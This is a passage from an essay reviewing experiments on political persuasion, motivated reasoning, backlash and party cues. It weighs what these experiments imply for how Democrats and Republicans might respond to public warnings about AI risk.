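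Coppock accepts the findings on ratings, effort and choice of sources, but not the one on polarization. This study, too, had no comparison group. More importantly, each student read an unbalanced selection from a board that was balanced as a whole.

A hypothetical example shows how much that could matter. Suppose every argument moves every reader one point in the direction it argues for, on a 100-point scale of support for gun control. A supporter who starts at 70 reads six arguments for gun control and two against, and ends at 74. An opponent who starts at 30 reads two for and six against, and ends at 26. The two were persuaded in parallel, responding identically to every argument, but the gap between them grew from 40 points to 48, which would look like polarization.

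In a later experiment, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson dealt with this by randomly varying how much unwelcome information appeared on each person's board. Small amounts had no effect distinguishable from zero, and larger amounts moved people in the direction of the information. Redlawsk and colleagues thought they had found a tipping point at which motivated reasoners give in. Coppock thinks a simpler explanation is that people respond to information, and respond more when there is more of it.

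Coppock's objection is compatible with a real widening gap, because people also choose what to read outside the laboratory. If their choices are one-sided enough, their views will move apart even if they would respond alike to any given page. A Republican who follows technology investors and a Democrat who follows AI safety researchers could end up much further apart on AI. However, Guess and Coppock cite a study of partisan Facebook users, who preferred news that suited their side but still read a good deal that didn't.

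### Disliking an argument and being moved by it

Biased evaluation has replicated much better than polarization in the reruns. Coppock finds it in his own experiments, but he disputes the step from "people think this argument is weak" to "this argument had no effect on them" or, worse, "it had the opposite effect". He blames some of the confusion on the word "reject". Researchers who write that people reject evidence often mean only that people disliked it, but readers take them to mean that it changed nobody's mind.

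Coppock's example of the climate sceptic showed that biased evaluation doesn't prove motivated reasoning, and he thinks the same is true of disconfirmation bias. People naturally spend more effort criticising arguments they consider weak, and it would be odd to argue against something one agrees with.

Velez and Liu found in the same experiment that people judged opposing arguments critically and were still slightly persuaded by them. Participants rated the strength of arguments for and against a position they cared about deeply, and on a seven-point scale they scored the arguments they agreed with 2.7 points higher on average. The gap was about half a point on an issue where the same people had no strong opinion. Participants also wrote more dismissive comments about arguments against their position. Yet those who read only opposing arguments ended up less certain of their position than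 those who read only supporting ones, by 0.13 to 0.17 points on a nine-point scale.

Asking people how convincing they find a warning about AI is therefore useful, but it can't replace measuring their concern about AI. Republicans might rate a warning much lower than Democrats do, even if it increases both groups' concern by about the same amount.

### Arguing with people about what matters most to them

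Defenders of the older studies can also reply that Guess and Coppock's participants may not have cared enough about the issues. Someone may have a clear opinion about the death penalty but rarely think about it, and an issue's national importance doesn't show how much it matters to a particular person. Velez and Liu designed five experiments to address this objection by letting participants choose the issue.

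Participants wrote a sentence describing a political issue they cared about deeply and their position on it. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, turned the sentence into a survey question and wrote arguments on the same issue. Across the first three experiments, people named 66 different topics. Abortion, health care, gun control, immigration and climate change made up just under half of the answers. In the second experiment, 76% of people had held their view for more than four years.

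| Experiment | Arguments against the person's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single sentences, neutral in tone | Strength of attitude unchanged; certainty slightly lower in one condition |
| 2 | Single sentences, neutral in tone | Strength unchanged; certainty slightly lower |
| 3 | A forceful but civil paragraph | Strength 0.51 points lower; certainty unchanged |
| 4 | A hostile paragraph | Willingness to defend the position 0.19 higher; willingness to bear costs for it 0.18 higher |
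| 5 | A civil paragraph | Willingness to defend 0.22 lower; willingness to bear costs not clearly changed |
| 5 | A hostile paragraph | Willingness to defend unchanged; willingness to bear costs 0.20 higher |

In the first two experiments, Velez and Liu also tried to create directional goals. They told some participants to set their feelings aside and judge whether each argument was true, and told others not to worry about accuracy and to think about how the argument fitted their existing beliefs. Even the second group showed no polarization, but polarization would have been hard to detect. In the first experiment, average certainty was already 97 out of 100 before anyone read an argument, so hardly anyone could become more certain.

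The third experiment doesn't have this weakness, because attitudes moved a long way in the other direction. Reading a paragraph of passionate disagreement weakened people's attitudes by half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with reading an unrelated text. The effect was similar across ideological groups, which is the closest the study comes to comparing parties. It was larger among people who knew more about politics, whom motivated reasoning theorists usually expect to be best at resisting.

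For the last two experiments, Velez and Liu changed the tone and the measures. They instructed the model to write an emotionally charged paragraph attacking what the person had written. A participant who wanted free tuition at public universities read that the idea was absurd and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. To leave room for attitudes to harden, they asked how willing people were to defend their position, for example in a public interview, and what sacrifices they would make for it, such as losing a friend or going to jail. Under 1% of the comparison group gave the highest possible answers on sacrifices.

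Hostile arguments made people more willing to bear costs in both experiments, which is the best evidence of polarization in the work described here. It is less clear that the hostility caused this. In the fifth experiment, the effect on costs was 0.20 points for the hostile paragraph and 0.09 for the civil one, each with a standard error of 0.07. If the groups were about the same size, the difference of 0.11 also has a standard error of about 0.07, so it isn't statistically significant. The evidence that tone mattered is stronger for willingness to defend the position, which fell after a civil paragraph but not after a hostile one. However, the hostile paragraph merely failed to persuade people, and the increase seen in the fourth experiment didn't reappear.

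The new measures also capture something different from the old ones. A person who says she would go to jail for free tuition may just be angry, and no surer than before that free tuition is a good idea. Velez and Liu suggest that people answer aggression with aggression, which they could do without reasoning their way to a conclusion they wanted.

Velez and Liu report no separate result for AI, but some people surely hold views about it with this kind of conviction, such as researchers who have spent years warning of catastrophe or founders who believe that AI will cure most diseases. These experiments suggest that a civil argument against such a person's view would probably weaken it a little or leave it unchanged, while a contemptuous one might make them more willing to fight for it. Telling a committed enthusiast that only greedy or reckless people build advanced AI could easily have that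 effect, as could telling a worried researcher that the danger is a childish fantasy.

Few voters treat AI as a voting issue, so most are nowhere near this committed. The results for less important issues in the second experiment are probably a better guide to how they would respond. On those issues, among people told to judge accuracy, reading only opposing arguments lowered certainty by 0.52 points compared with reading only supporting ones. The effect was 0.17 points on the issues they cared about most. Among people told to think about their own beliefs, the effect on the less important issues was close to zero.

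Tone could still make the parties respond differently. If a warning insults Republicans for trusting technology companies and they respond worse than Democrats do, the insult may be the reason. A politer version of the same warning might move both parties alike.

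## Information experiments on other political issues

More recent survey experiments are larger than the laboratory studies of 1979 and 2006, often use real political messages, and in many cases let researchers compare Democrats with Republicans. Members of both parties usually change their views in the same direction, but often by different amounts.

### A senator's case for a flat tax

In 2015 Senator Rand Paul, who was seeking the Republican presidential nomination, proposed a flat income tax of 14.5% in a *Wall Street Journal* article. He argued mainly that a single rate would be fairer. He also promised to close loopholes, so that the rich would not benefit unduly, and to balance the budget.

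Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested whether Paul's article changed people's minds. They recruited about 3,570 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them $1 for each survey. About a sixth of them read the article, laid out as it had appeared in the newspaper. The others read one of four other opinion articles, or nothing. Everyone then rated their support for a flat tax on incomes above $50,000 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers asked again later without showing the article, and 84% of participants responded after 10 days and 69% after 30 days.

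They also ran the experiment on people who might be harder to persuade. They emailed more than 32,000 journalists, congressional staff, lawyers and others who work in or near politics, and about 2,170 took part.

Coppock breaks down the flat-tax results by party, for people who answered both immediately and ten days later. The table shows the effect of Paul's article in points on the seven-point scale, with standard errors in brackets.

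| Sample | Party | At once | After ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Republicans | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.91 (0.22) |
| Mechanical Turk | Democrats | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.15) |
| Policy professionals | Republicans | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.25) |
| Policy professionals | Democrats | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.13 (0.20) |

Among Mechanical Turk participants, the article at first shifted Republicans' views on the flat tax about twice as much as Democrats'. After ten days, the shift among Republicans was nearly three times as large, because the effect faded faster among Democrats. The parties were more than a point apart on the flat tax without the article, and reading it widened the gap by about 0.6 points. But it also made Democrats more favourable to a Republican senator's tax plan, and some of that change lasted.

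The results for policy professionals are too noisy to say much about party. After ten days, neither party's effect was distinguishable from zero.

Paul's article also identified him as a Republican, which is a party cue. Coppock thinks the arguments caused most of the article's effect, since Paul was trying to set his plan apart from those of other Republicans. Still, the cue may have made the article more persuasive to Republicans and less persuasive to Democrats, so the arguments may not account for all of the difference between the parties.

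The other four articles, also libertarian, covered spending on the Amtrak railway, climate change, health care for veterans and the benefits of Wall Street. Across all five articles, the average effect among Mechanical Turk participants was 0.88 points for Republicans and 0.58 for Democrats. The difference of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.09, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Coppock and colleagues had expected Democrats to be less receptive to libertarian arguments, and they emphasise that both parties moved in the direction the writers wanted.

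Democrats moved about two-thirds as far as Republicans in response to right-leaning arguments. The experiment included no left-wing articles, so we can't tell whether people respond more to arguments that fit their politics or whether these Republicans were easier to persuade in general.

The effects were also surprisingly large. The articles moved opinion by between 0.28 and 0.70 standard deviations on scales that combined several questions about each issue, whereas Coppock describes a tenth of a standard deviation as typical. One likely reason is that the researchers chose questions close to what each article argued. An AI experiment could produce a similarly large effect by showing people an article about losing control of AI and then asking them about that risk.

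About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it barely shrank further by day 30. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an article brings certain considerations to mind, an effect that wears off quickly, and also teaches people something, which lasts longer.

### The rest of Coppock's experiments

*Persuasion in Parallel* draws on 23 survey experiments, some with national samples and others with convenience samples such as Mechanical Turk workers. Coppock ran several with colleagues, reanalysed other researchers' experiments, and repeated some of those on new participants. The issues include immigration, free trade, drone strikes, income inequality, job losses and the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks.

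Coppock's claim that the pattern is general rests on the variety of these experiments. Any one experiment might have used an unusually agreeable message. Many of them were also designed by people with no stake in his hypothesis. He reports no backlash in any of them. He finds some statistically significant differences between groups but considers them rarely important politically, giving the example of a message that moves Democrats by 3 percentage points and Republicans by 5.

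That seems right for deciding whether it's worth talking to the other side, but less obviously right for a campaign deciding where its money will have the most effect, since a message like that works two-thirds better on Republicans.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) looked for backlash in 20 experiments, dividing people by demographic group, by prior attitude and by combinations of the two, and found none. His later book grew out of this work, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

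There is less evidence on how long persuasion lasts. In twelve of the book's experiments, researchers questioned participants again later, but only the study of opinion articles followed them for as long as 30 days. These results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how a warning about AI would affect opinion a year later.

### The minimum wage and gun control

Guess and Coppock tested messages on both sides of an issue, which the study of opinion articles did not do. In their minimum wage experiment, most of the 1,169 participants on Mechanical Turk watched videos arguing for or against an increase. Participants said what they thought the federal minimum wage should be, in dollars, and how strongly they favoured raising it from $7.25.

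Guess and Coppock ran their gun control experiment on a national sample of 2,122 people in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. They showed some participants graphs from a fictitious study in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults. Others saw graphs showing the opposite, and a comparison group saw neither. The timing should have made backlash more likely, because the country was arguing angrily about guns.

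The table gives the effects by party, after adjustment for participants' background and, in the minimum wage experiment, their earlier answers.

| Question | Message | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage | For an increase | +$1.51 (0.28) | +$0.80 (0.37) |
| Preferred minimum wage | Against an increase | −$1.38 (0.24) | −$1.05 (0.28) |
| Support for an increase (1 to 7) | For an increase | +0.41 (0.11) | +0.52 (0.28) |
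| Support for an increase (1 to 7) | Against an increase | −0.55 (0.17) | +0.11 (0.27) |
| Support for stricter gun laws | Stricter laws work | −1 point (3) | +10 points (5) |
| Support for stricter gun laws | Stricter laws backfire | −6 points (3) | −4 points (5) |

The party labels in the gun control rows of Guess and Coppock's appendix are almost certainly swapped. As labeled, 39% of Democrats in the comparison group supported stricter gun laws, compared with 91% of Republicans.

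On the dollar question, all four effects are in the direction of the message. Democrats moved further than Republicans both times, but the analysis included only 226 Republicans and neither difference is statistically significant.

The results on support for an increase are less clear. Videos against an increase lowered support among Democrats and had no detectable effect on Republicans. The difference between the parties is 0.66 points, with a standard error of about 0.32, so it just reaches significance. Under partisan motivated reasoning, Democrats should resist these videos more than Republicans do. But I wouldn't base a theory on one borderline result among so many comparisons, especially since the same videos did lower the wage that Republicans wanted.

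Prior opinion made a clearer difference. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, videos in favour of an increase raised support by 0.77 points among people who had opposed one and by 0.35 among people who already supported it, which brought the two sides slightly closer together. The supporters averaged about 6.3 out of 7, so their support could not rise much further.

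The same limit applies to gun control, where 91% of Democrats already supported stricter laws, which left little room for an increase. Graphs in favour of stricter laws may have raised support by 10 points among Republicans and not at all among Democrats. Graphs against stricter laws lowered support by similar amounts in both parties. All of these estimates are imprecise.

Guess and Coppock found one hint of backlash. Among the 355 people who considered gun control unimportant, the graphs against stricter laws slightly raised support for gun control on a scale combining several policies. The result is weak and isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. It also doesn't fit motivated reasoning, which predicts the most resistance among people who care the most about an issue.

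### Presidential advertisements

Political advertisements are a harder test, because viewers know which side each one supports. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) reports 59 experiments with a total of 34,000 participants, run during the 2016 presidential campaign. In most weeks, the researchers showed a new national sample either one or two current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they planned to vote.

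On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points in the intended direction. Its effect on voting intentions, 0.7 percentage points, was indistinguishable from zero. Democrats and Republicans did not differ detectably in how much they responded overall.

The next table separates the advertisements by the side they favored. Positive numbers mean an advertisement worked as intended, whether it promoted one candidate or attacked the other.

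| Effect on candidate ratings (1 to 5) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements helping Democrats | 0.106 (0.027) | 0.039 (0.036) |
| Advertisements helping Republicans | −0.026 (0.049) | 0.048 (0.039) |

Democrats responded to their own side's advertisements but not to the other side's, a statistically significant difference of 0.13 points. Republicans responded about equally to both, and neither effect is clearly above zero. Coppock and colleagues call this partial support for the idea that messages work better on people who share the sender's party.

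They conclude that the effects are small for everyone, which is true in absolute terms, but the effects vary a good deal relative to the average. They estimate that the true effects on candidate ratings, calculated separately by party and by whether people lived in a battleground state, have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, three times the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, more than a third of them are negative, though mostly tiny. This doesn't refute parallel persuasion, because campaign advertisements mix arguments with party cues, but "the same for everyone" is too strong a description.

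The study also shows how small experiments can mislead. A few of the weekly results were as large as half a point in one direction or the other. If researchers had published only those, other people would have invented explanations for why one advertisement worked and another backfired. Across all 59 results, most of the variation in the average effects looks like chance. Anyone who tests a dozen AI warnings on a few hundred Republicans each should expect a couple of equally misleading results.

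### Language models that argue back

A chatbot can answer a person's own objections, which an article or advertisement cannot do. If people resist persuasion by thinking of counterarguments, a conversation gives them ample opportunity to raise those arguments.

For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked 6,157 people in November 2025 about a $15 minimum wage or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some then talked to a model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI that argued against the opinion they had just given. In a typical conversation, the participant wrote 68 words and the model wrote 757.

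Chen and colleagues describe their findings, which also cover an earlier experiment, as mostly robust across issues and across the side the chatbot took. Since supporters heard only opposing arguments and opponents heard only supporting ones, this suggests that both groups moved toward the position they had opposed. This is good evidence against backlash, and it comes from a setting where people could argue back.

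The chatbot experiment is weaker evidence that persuasion is parallel. Supporters and opponents heard different arguments, so even identical effects wouldn't show that they respond alike to the same one. The experiment also didn't test how people respond to a chatbot that agrees with them, and it compared people by prior opinion, not by party.

### Evidence on the other side

The contrary evidence most relevant to AI comes from experiments on new technologies. In 2011, Druckman and Bolsen published a study of genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic carbon tubes used in industry. They found that once people had formed an opinion about a technology, it influenced how they interpreted later facts.

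People have had years to hear both sides of most of the issues Coppock studied. Opinions about an unfamiliar technology may rest on a single early impression, and Druckman and Bolsen's result suggests that even this can bias how people judge later information. If many Republicans first hear about AI as a race against China, and many Democrats first hear about it as a threat to jobs, the two groups might respond differently to the same warning about losing control of AI, even without guidance from party leaders.

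There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. People who interpret information in a biased way may still change their views, as the rerun of the capital punishment study showed. The finding also separates people by their early opinions, so it implies a difference between Democrats and Republicans only if their early opinions differed.

Other researchers have reported backlash. Guess and Coppock list several cases, including Zhou's 2016 finding that some messages about climate change had the opposite of their intended effect on Republicans. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found in 2010 that correcting false claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq could strengthen belief in those claims. Nyhan and colleagues later found that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to get vaccinated, and a second study reproduced that result.

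The Iraq finding has not held up. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried 36 versions of the experiment on a range of issues and found backlash in only one. In a later book they tested more than 50 corrections and found no backlash. Nyhan and Reifler have since worked with Wood and Porter, and Sides said in 2023 that this joint work and Coppock's book had "really tipped the scales against backlash effects". The vaccine result is harder to dismiss, but it concerns what people intend to do about their own health, which is different from a political opinion.

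Backlash therefore looks rare. The evidence for unequal effects is much stronger than the evidence for backlash. Republicans shifted their views more than Democrats did after reading libertarian articles, and Democrats responded more to Democratic advertisements than to Republican ones.

### Objections from Coppock's critics

The five political scientists in Coppock and colleagues' 2023 discussion mostly accepted his experimental results but doubted how much those results reveal about politics outside a survey, partly because most messages there come with party cues.

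Sides objected that survey experiments force people to consume information they might otherwise avoid. He added that field experiments, which study people in their ordinary lives, probably find smaller effects. The study of opinion articles describes one such experiment, which randomly sent Virginia households the left-leaning *Washington Post*, the right-leaning *Washington Times* or neither. The newspapers had little effect on knowledge or on opinions about political events, but receiving either one, even the right-leaning one, increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor.

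Druckman replied that Sides had set too high a standard, since information can matter without mattering more than party cues. Coppock and colleagues had already conceded in 2018 that their estimates may be an upper bound. They estimated that even a very successful opinion article reaches about 0.2% of American adults, so if it persuades a tenth of its readers, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points.

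A comparison between parties depends on whether one party avoids the message more than the other. Suppose a warning about AI raises concern by 5 points among everyone who reads it, but 40% of Democrats and only 20% of Republicans read it. Average concern then rises by 2 points among Democrats and 1 point among Republicans. A survey experiment would correctly find equal effects among readers but miss the unequal effect on the public.

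Mutz raised the related problem that researchers seldom check whether people believed what they read. If Republicans change their views less than Democrats after reading a warning, they may have doubted its facts, or accepted them but not thought them important. Asking participants about the facts themselves would help distinguish these two explanations.

Little pointed out that Coppock's participants all see the same information, whereas in ordinary life partisans often see different information. He considered this compatible with Coppock's findings, since one-sided news can drive apart people who respond alike. That could help explain why the parties have diverged on issues such as abortion.

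Occasionally a news story reaches nearly everyone. In April 1998, 32% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans believed that President Clinton had had an affair with Monica Lewinsky, according to polls that Coppock cites. By the end of July, both figures had risen by 14 points. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect on opinion, at least until the parties began to argue about who was to blame.

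Mutz also asked how parallel persuasion could produce consensus if the two sides always stay the same distance apart. Druckman agreed that it leaves the original gap largely in place, and doubted that people with different values would ever converge on policy. He and Little both noted that they could more easily converge on facts.

Under Bayes' rule, two people who respond identically to evidence can move further apart before they converge. Suppose one reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will escape human control and another thinks there is a 50% chance. Both read a series of pages, each with independent evidence that multiplies their odds by 1.5. After one page they are at 14% and 60%, so the gap has grown from 40 points to 46. After ten pages they are at 86% and 98%, and the gap has shrunk to 12 points. Real warnings about AI tend to repeat one another, however, so ten articles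 rarely provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

A partisan gap that never closes may not matter much for policy. If support for a law rises from 60% to 70% among Democrats and from 30% to 40% among Republicans, and the parties are the same size, overall support rises from 45% to a 55% majority, even though the gap between the parties is still 30 points.

Sides asked whether one party could move two or three times as far as the other and still count as parallel. He acknowledged a partial answer himself, which is that survey answers are a crude measure of underlying opinion, so equal changes in opinion can produce unequal changes in answers. The gun control experiment provides realistic starting points, with 91% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans supporting stricter laws. Suppose opinion in each party follows a bell curve, people say yes if they are above some threshold, and a message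 shifts everyone by a quarter of a standard deviation. Support then rises by about 3 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, because many more Republicans were just below the threshold.

This reply is most convincing when one party is near the top or bottom of the scale. It is less convincing for the flat tax, where average support without the article was 3.7 out of 7 and both parties had plenty of room to move. It also risks making Coppock's claim that people move by "about the same amount" untestable. If any unequal result could reflect equal changes in underlying opinion, only movement in opposite directions could count against his hypothesis.

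## Experiments with party cues and named messengers

Coppock's hypothesis doesn't cover party cues, but many real warnings about AI come with one, as when a Democratic senator gives the warning or President Trump dismisses it.

### Where Coppock draws the line

Coppock leaves cues out because, unlike arguments, they have no fixed direction. But he suspects that they are one of the main reasons the parties disagree, along with the different information each side sees.

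He admits that the distinction "can sometimes be blurry", and the exemption makes the hypothesis harder to disprove. If a message moved the parties in opposite directions, a defender could search the text for a cue and would probably find one. Testing sources and information separately helps with this problem.

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments on Covid vaccines and masks, with 85,191 respondents between 2020 and 2022. In the endorsement experiments, people read a description of a vaccine, which sometimes named a person who had endorsed it, and then said how likely they were to get it. The table shows some of the results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets where available.

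| Message | When | Average effect | Effect by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses the vaccine | October 2020 | −9.2 (2.6) | Negative among Democrats, positive among strong Republicans |
| Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, endorses it | October 2020 | +5.5 (2.4) | No clear difference |
| Biden endorses it | Spring 2021, unvaccinated people only | −9.7 (3.6) | No clear difference |
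| Obama endorses it | Spring 2021, unvaccinated people only | −10.9 (3.5) | No clear difference |
| The CDC, the federal public health agency, recommends a mask policy | June 2021 | +6.0 (0.7) | No clear difference |
| Facts about a winter surge and booster shots | Autumn 2022 | More than +8 | Similar |

Trump's endorsement had the effect Coppock expects of a cue. The mask result is more surprising because that message contained no argument. The researchers only added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one of the possible answers, and people in both parties became more likely to choose it. The estimated effect fell by 0.1 points (standard error 0.3) with each step along a seven-category scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, which comes to a difference of 0.6 points between the two ends, give or take about 3.5. The result also passed an equivalence test with a margin of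 5 points.

A message can name its source, and even consist of little else, without dividing the parties. Its effect seems to depend on whether people associate the source with a party, and that association can change. By spring 2021, after Trump had turned on Fauci, Fauci's endorsement no longer raised intentions to get vaccinated. The later sample included only people who were still unvaccinated, so this may reflect different respondents rather than a change in his reputation. A government body that tests AI models might start out like the CDC in this experiment and lose that standing if a president attacks it.

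Endorsements from Biden and Obama put off unvaccinated Democrats too, which doesn't fit the usual account of cues. Baxter-King and colleagues were surprised, and suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated by then may have had weak ties to the party.

### How far people follow their party

In an experiment published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students a report about a proposed welfare policy that was either generous, paying about $800 a month to a family with one child, or strict, paying $250. When the report did not mention parties, liberal students preferred the generous policy and conservative students the strict one. When it said which party backed the proposal, students tended to support their own party's policy, whichever version it was, but they thought the details had decided their opinion. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* calls this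 people's "blindness" to the power of group identity. It also cites a 2019 experiment by Hill and Huber, in which people who learned how each party had voted in Congress moved their positions towards those of their party's representatives.

Trump often took both sides of an issue, so in an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could accurately tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans followed him in either direction. Strong Republicans, people who knew little about politics and people who approved of Trump were among the most likely to follow him. So were self-described conservatives, even when the policy was liberal.

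Democrats may respond to party cues much as Republicans do. The preprint *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* found similar responses across ideology, though ideology and party aren't identical.

Trump can probably sway Republicans more on AI than on most issues, since so many of them are unsure what they think of his handling of it. But Barber and Pope's experiment shows only that a cue moves opinion, not whether people who have heard the cue stop listening to arguments.

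### Does a cue weaken the arguments?

James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus addressed this in 2013 with two issues, oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They varied how strong the arguments for and against each policy were, and whether participants learned where the parties stood. Some participants also read that the parties were far apart on the issue, and others read that they were not.

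*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus in which participants moved towards their party's position only when told that the parties were polarized. Their ratings of the arguments shifted in the same way. Druckman and colleagues concluded that polarization makes party endorsements more influential and substantive arguments less so, and makes people more confident in the opinions they form.

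The experiment had 26 conditions, and the smallest had 44 participants. If answers on its seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, a comparison between two groups of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than many effects in this literature. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single comparison.

Two of the other experiments that Pate and colleagues summarise support partisan motivated reasoning. In a 2014 study by Bolsen and colleagues, participants who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party about an energy law. Mullinix found in 2016 that people's support for a proposal depended partly on party endorsements, polarization and how much the proposal affected them personally.

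Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, reached a very different conclusion from a much larger experiment. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 people, all of them either Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Biden. Each person gave an opinion on five of 24 issues, which makes over 25,000 answers. Before each answer, participants saw one of four things:

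- their own leader's position
- a message arguing against that position
- both
- neither

One message cited a 2014 Senate report to argue that waterboarding suspected terrorists rarely produces reliable intelligence. Trump has said that waterboarding works. Trump voters who read the message moved towards its position, and moved about as far when they had also been told that Trump disagreed.

In general, too, learning a leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments had about the same effect with or without it. *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, an article by Rand and Tappin from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that this held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. Rand and Tappin had expected the opposite. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*,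 independently checked the analysis and got the same results.

One possible weakness is that many Republicans in 2021 already knew what Trump thought about tariffs or the border. They effectively had the cue in both conditions, so the comparison could not show how much his position interfered with the arguments. Prior knowledge can't fully explain the results, because the cues did move opinion, so some people must have learned something new from them. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a press release from MIT, mentions as another limitation that participants learned the leader's position without any of the justifications that partisan media would normally supply.

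Differences in design help reconcile the two experiments. Tappin and colleagues told people what one leader thought, whereas the cues that weakened arguments in the 2013 experiment described whole parties at odds with each other, which marked the issue as partisan. The 2013 experiment also gave people arguments on both sides, so it was easier for them to favour the ones that suited their party.

### A warning that the president opposes

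Suppose a survey measures support for slowing AI development from 0 to 100. A warning about losing control of AI raises support by 4 points in both parties. News that Trump opposes a slowdown lowers it by 6 points among Republicans and raises it by 3 among Democrats. (All of these figures are invented.)

| What people saw | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 65 | 15 |
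| The warning | 54 | 69 | 15 |
| Trump's opposition | 44 | 68 | 24 |
| Both, if the warning keeps its full effect | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| Both, if polarization cuts its effect on Republicans to 1 point | 45 | 72 | 27 |

The fourth row shows what Tappin and colleagues' result implies. Among Republicans who saw the cue, the warning raises support for a slowdown by 4 points, from 44 to 48. Their support is still lower than that of Republicans who saw neither message, because the cue lowers it by more than the warning raises it. Persuasion is parallel across the parties, and the cue accounts for all of the 9-point growth in the gap between them. Anyone who watched Republican support fall in the polls while warnings about AI multiplied could easily mistake the effect of cues for backlash against the warnings.

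The last row shows what could happen if the parties were as polarized as in the 2013 experiment. The warning would still help a little, but it would have a quarter of the effect among Republicans.

If a Democratic leader opposed the warning instead, and the cue had the same effects in reverse, Democrats would end at 63 and Republicans at 57. The gap would shrink to 6 points, mostly because Democrats had become less supportive.

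For now, the fourth row is probably the better guide to a warning that Trump opposes. Neither party is yet as united as the polarized condition described. Trump also objects specifically to slowing down, so his objection should affect support for a slowdown more than it affects fear of AI. If each party settles on a position and starts attacking the other's, the last row becomes more realistic.

### Hostility may matter more than the cue

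*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Jin Woo Kim, 2025) offers another way to reconcile the conflicting results. In a 2016 experiment, Kim showed about 1,500 people evidence that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, had either slowed or accelerated the growth of health costs. Whether the evidence was strong or weak, the views of Democrats and Republicans moved in parallel or slightly closer together. The effects had mostly disappeared 80 days later.

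In 2018 Kim repeated the experiment with 4,506 people and tried to make some of them angry. Participants first wrote either about what dissatisfied them about their own party or about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. Some then read a polite article, while others read the same facts mixed with insults, including one version that called Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

| Average movement towards the evidence | Calm setting | Hostile setting |
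|---|---|---|
| Evidence that suited the reader's party | 4 points | 7 points |
| Evidence that suited the other party | 6 points | 3 points |

The evidence narrowed the party gap by about 2 points in the calm setting but widened it by 5 points on average in the hostile settings. Even a polite article in favour of the law had no effect on Republicans who had just written about what they disliked in the Democratic Party, while Republicans who had criticised their own party shifted by 6 points after reading it.

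This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than most experiments provide. Kim randomly assigned the hostility and left the facts unchanged, so different prior beliefs can't explain the result. On average, though, people still moved slightly towards the unwelcome evidence, so there was no overall backlash.

Participants in Tappin and colleagues' study learned that their party's leader disagreed with a message, but nobody insulted them or reminded them why they disliked the other party. An AI warning that Trump calmly rejects might therefore lose little of its effect on Republicans, but it could lose about half if it reaches them during a heated partisan argument.

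### Is most of politics just cues?

That possibility leads to the most serious objection from the panel that discussed Coppock's book. Panelist Eunji Kim said that most persuasive messages in today's media contain group cues, and wondered how parallel persuasion could help explain why so many Republicans deny climate change or the result of an election. Sides asked for a real-world case in which information had mattered as much as competing cues, and wondered whether "these survey experiments are getting us anywhere".

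Druckman cited Tappin and colleagues' experiment, and one that John Bullock published in 2011, as evidence that the content of a message matters even when a cue is present. Little replied that the effect of cues must have a limit. Once a voter knows where her party stands, hearing it again should not change her view much, but she can always come across a new argument. He concluded that persuaders should rely more on information.

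Little also asked whether anyone would attribute the huge change in opinion on gay marriage to cues, and Mutz said no. Sides accepted that gay rights and marijuana legalisation are the best real-world evidence for parallel persuasion, although he thought cues had recently made Republicans less accepting of gay relationships.

Little's point about the ceiling is a good one for established issues, where most voters learned their party's position long ago. Few people have reached that ceiling on AI, so cues could have more influence there over the next few years than they now have on abortion or guns. Jin Woo Kim's results suggest that a cue repeated angrily can do damage even when it tells people nothing new.

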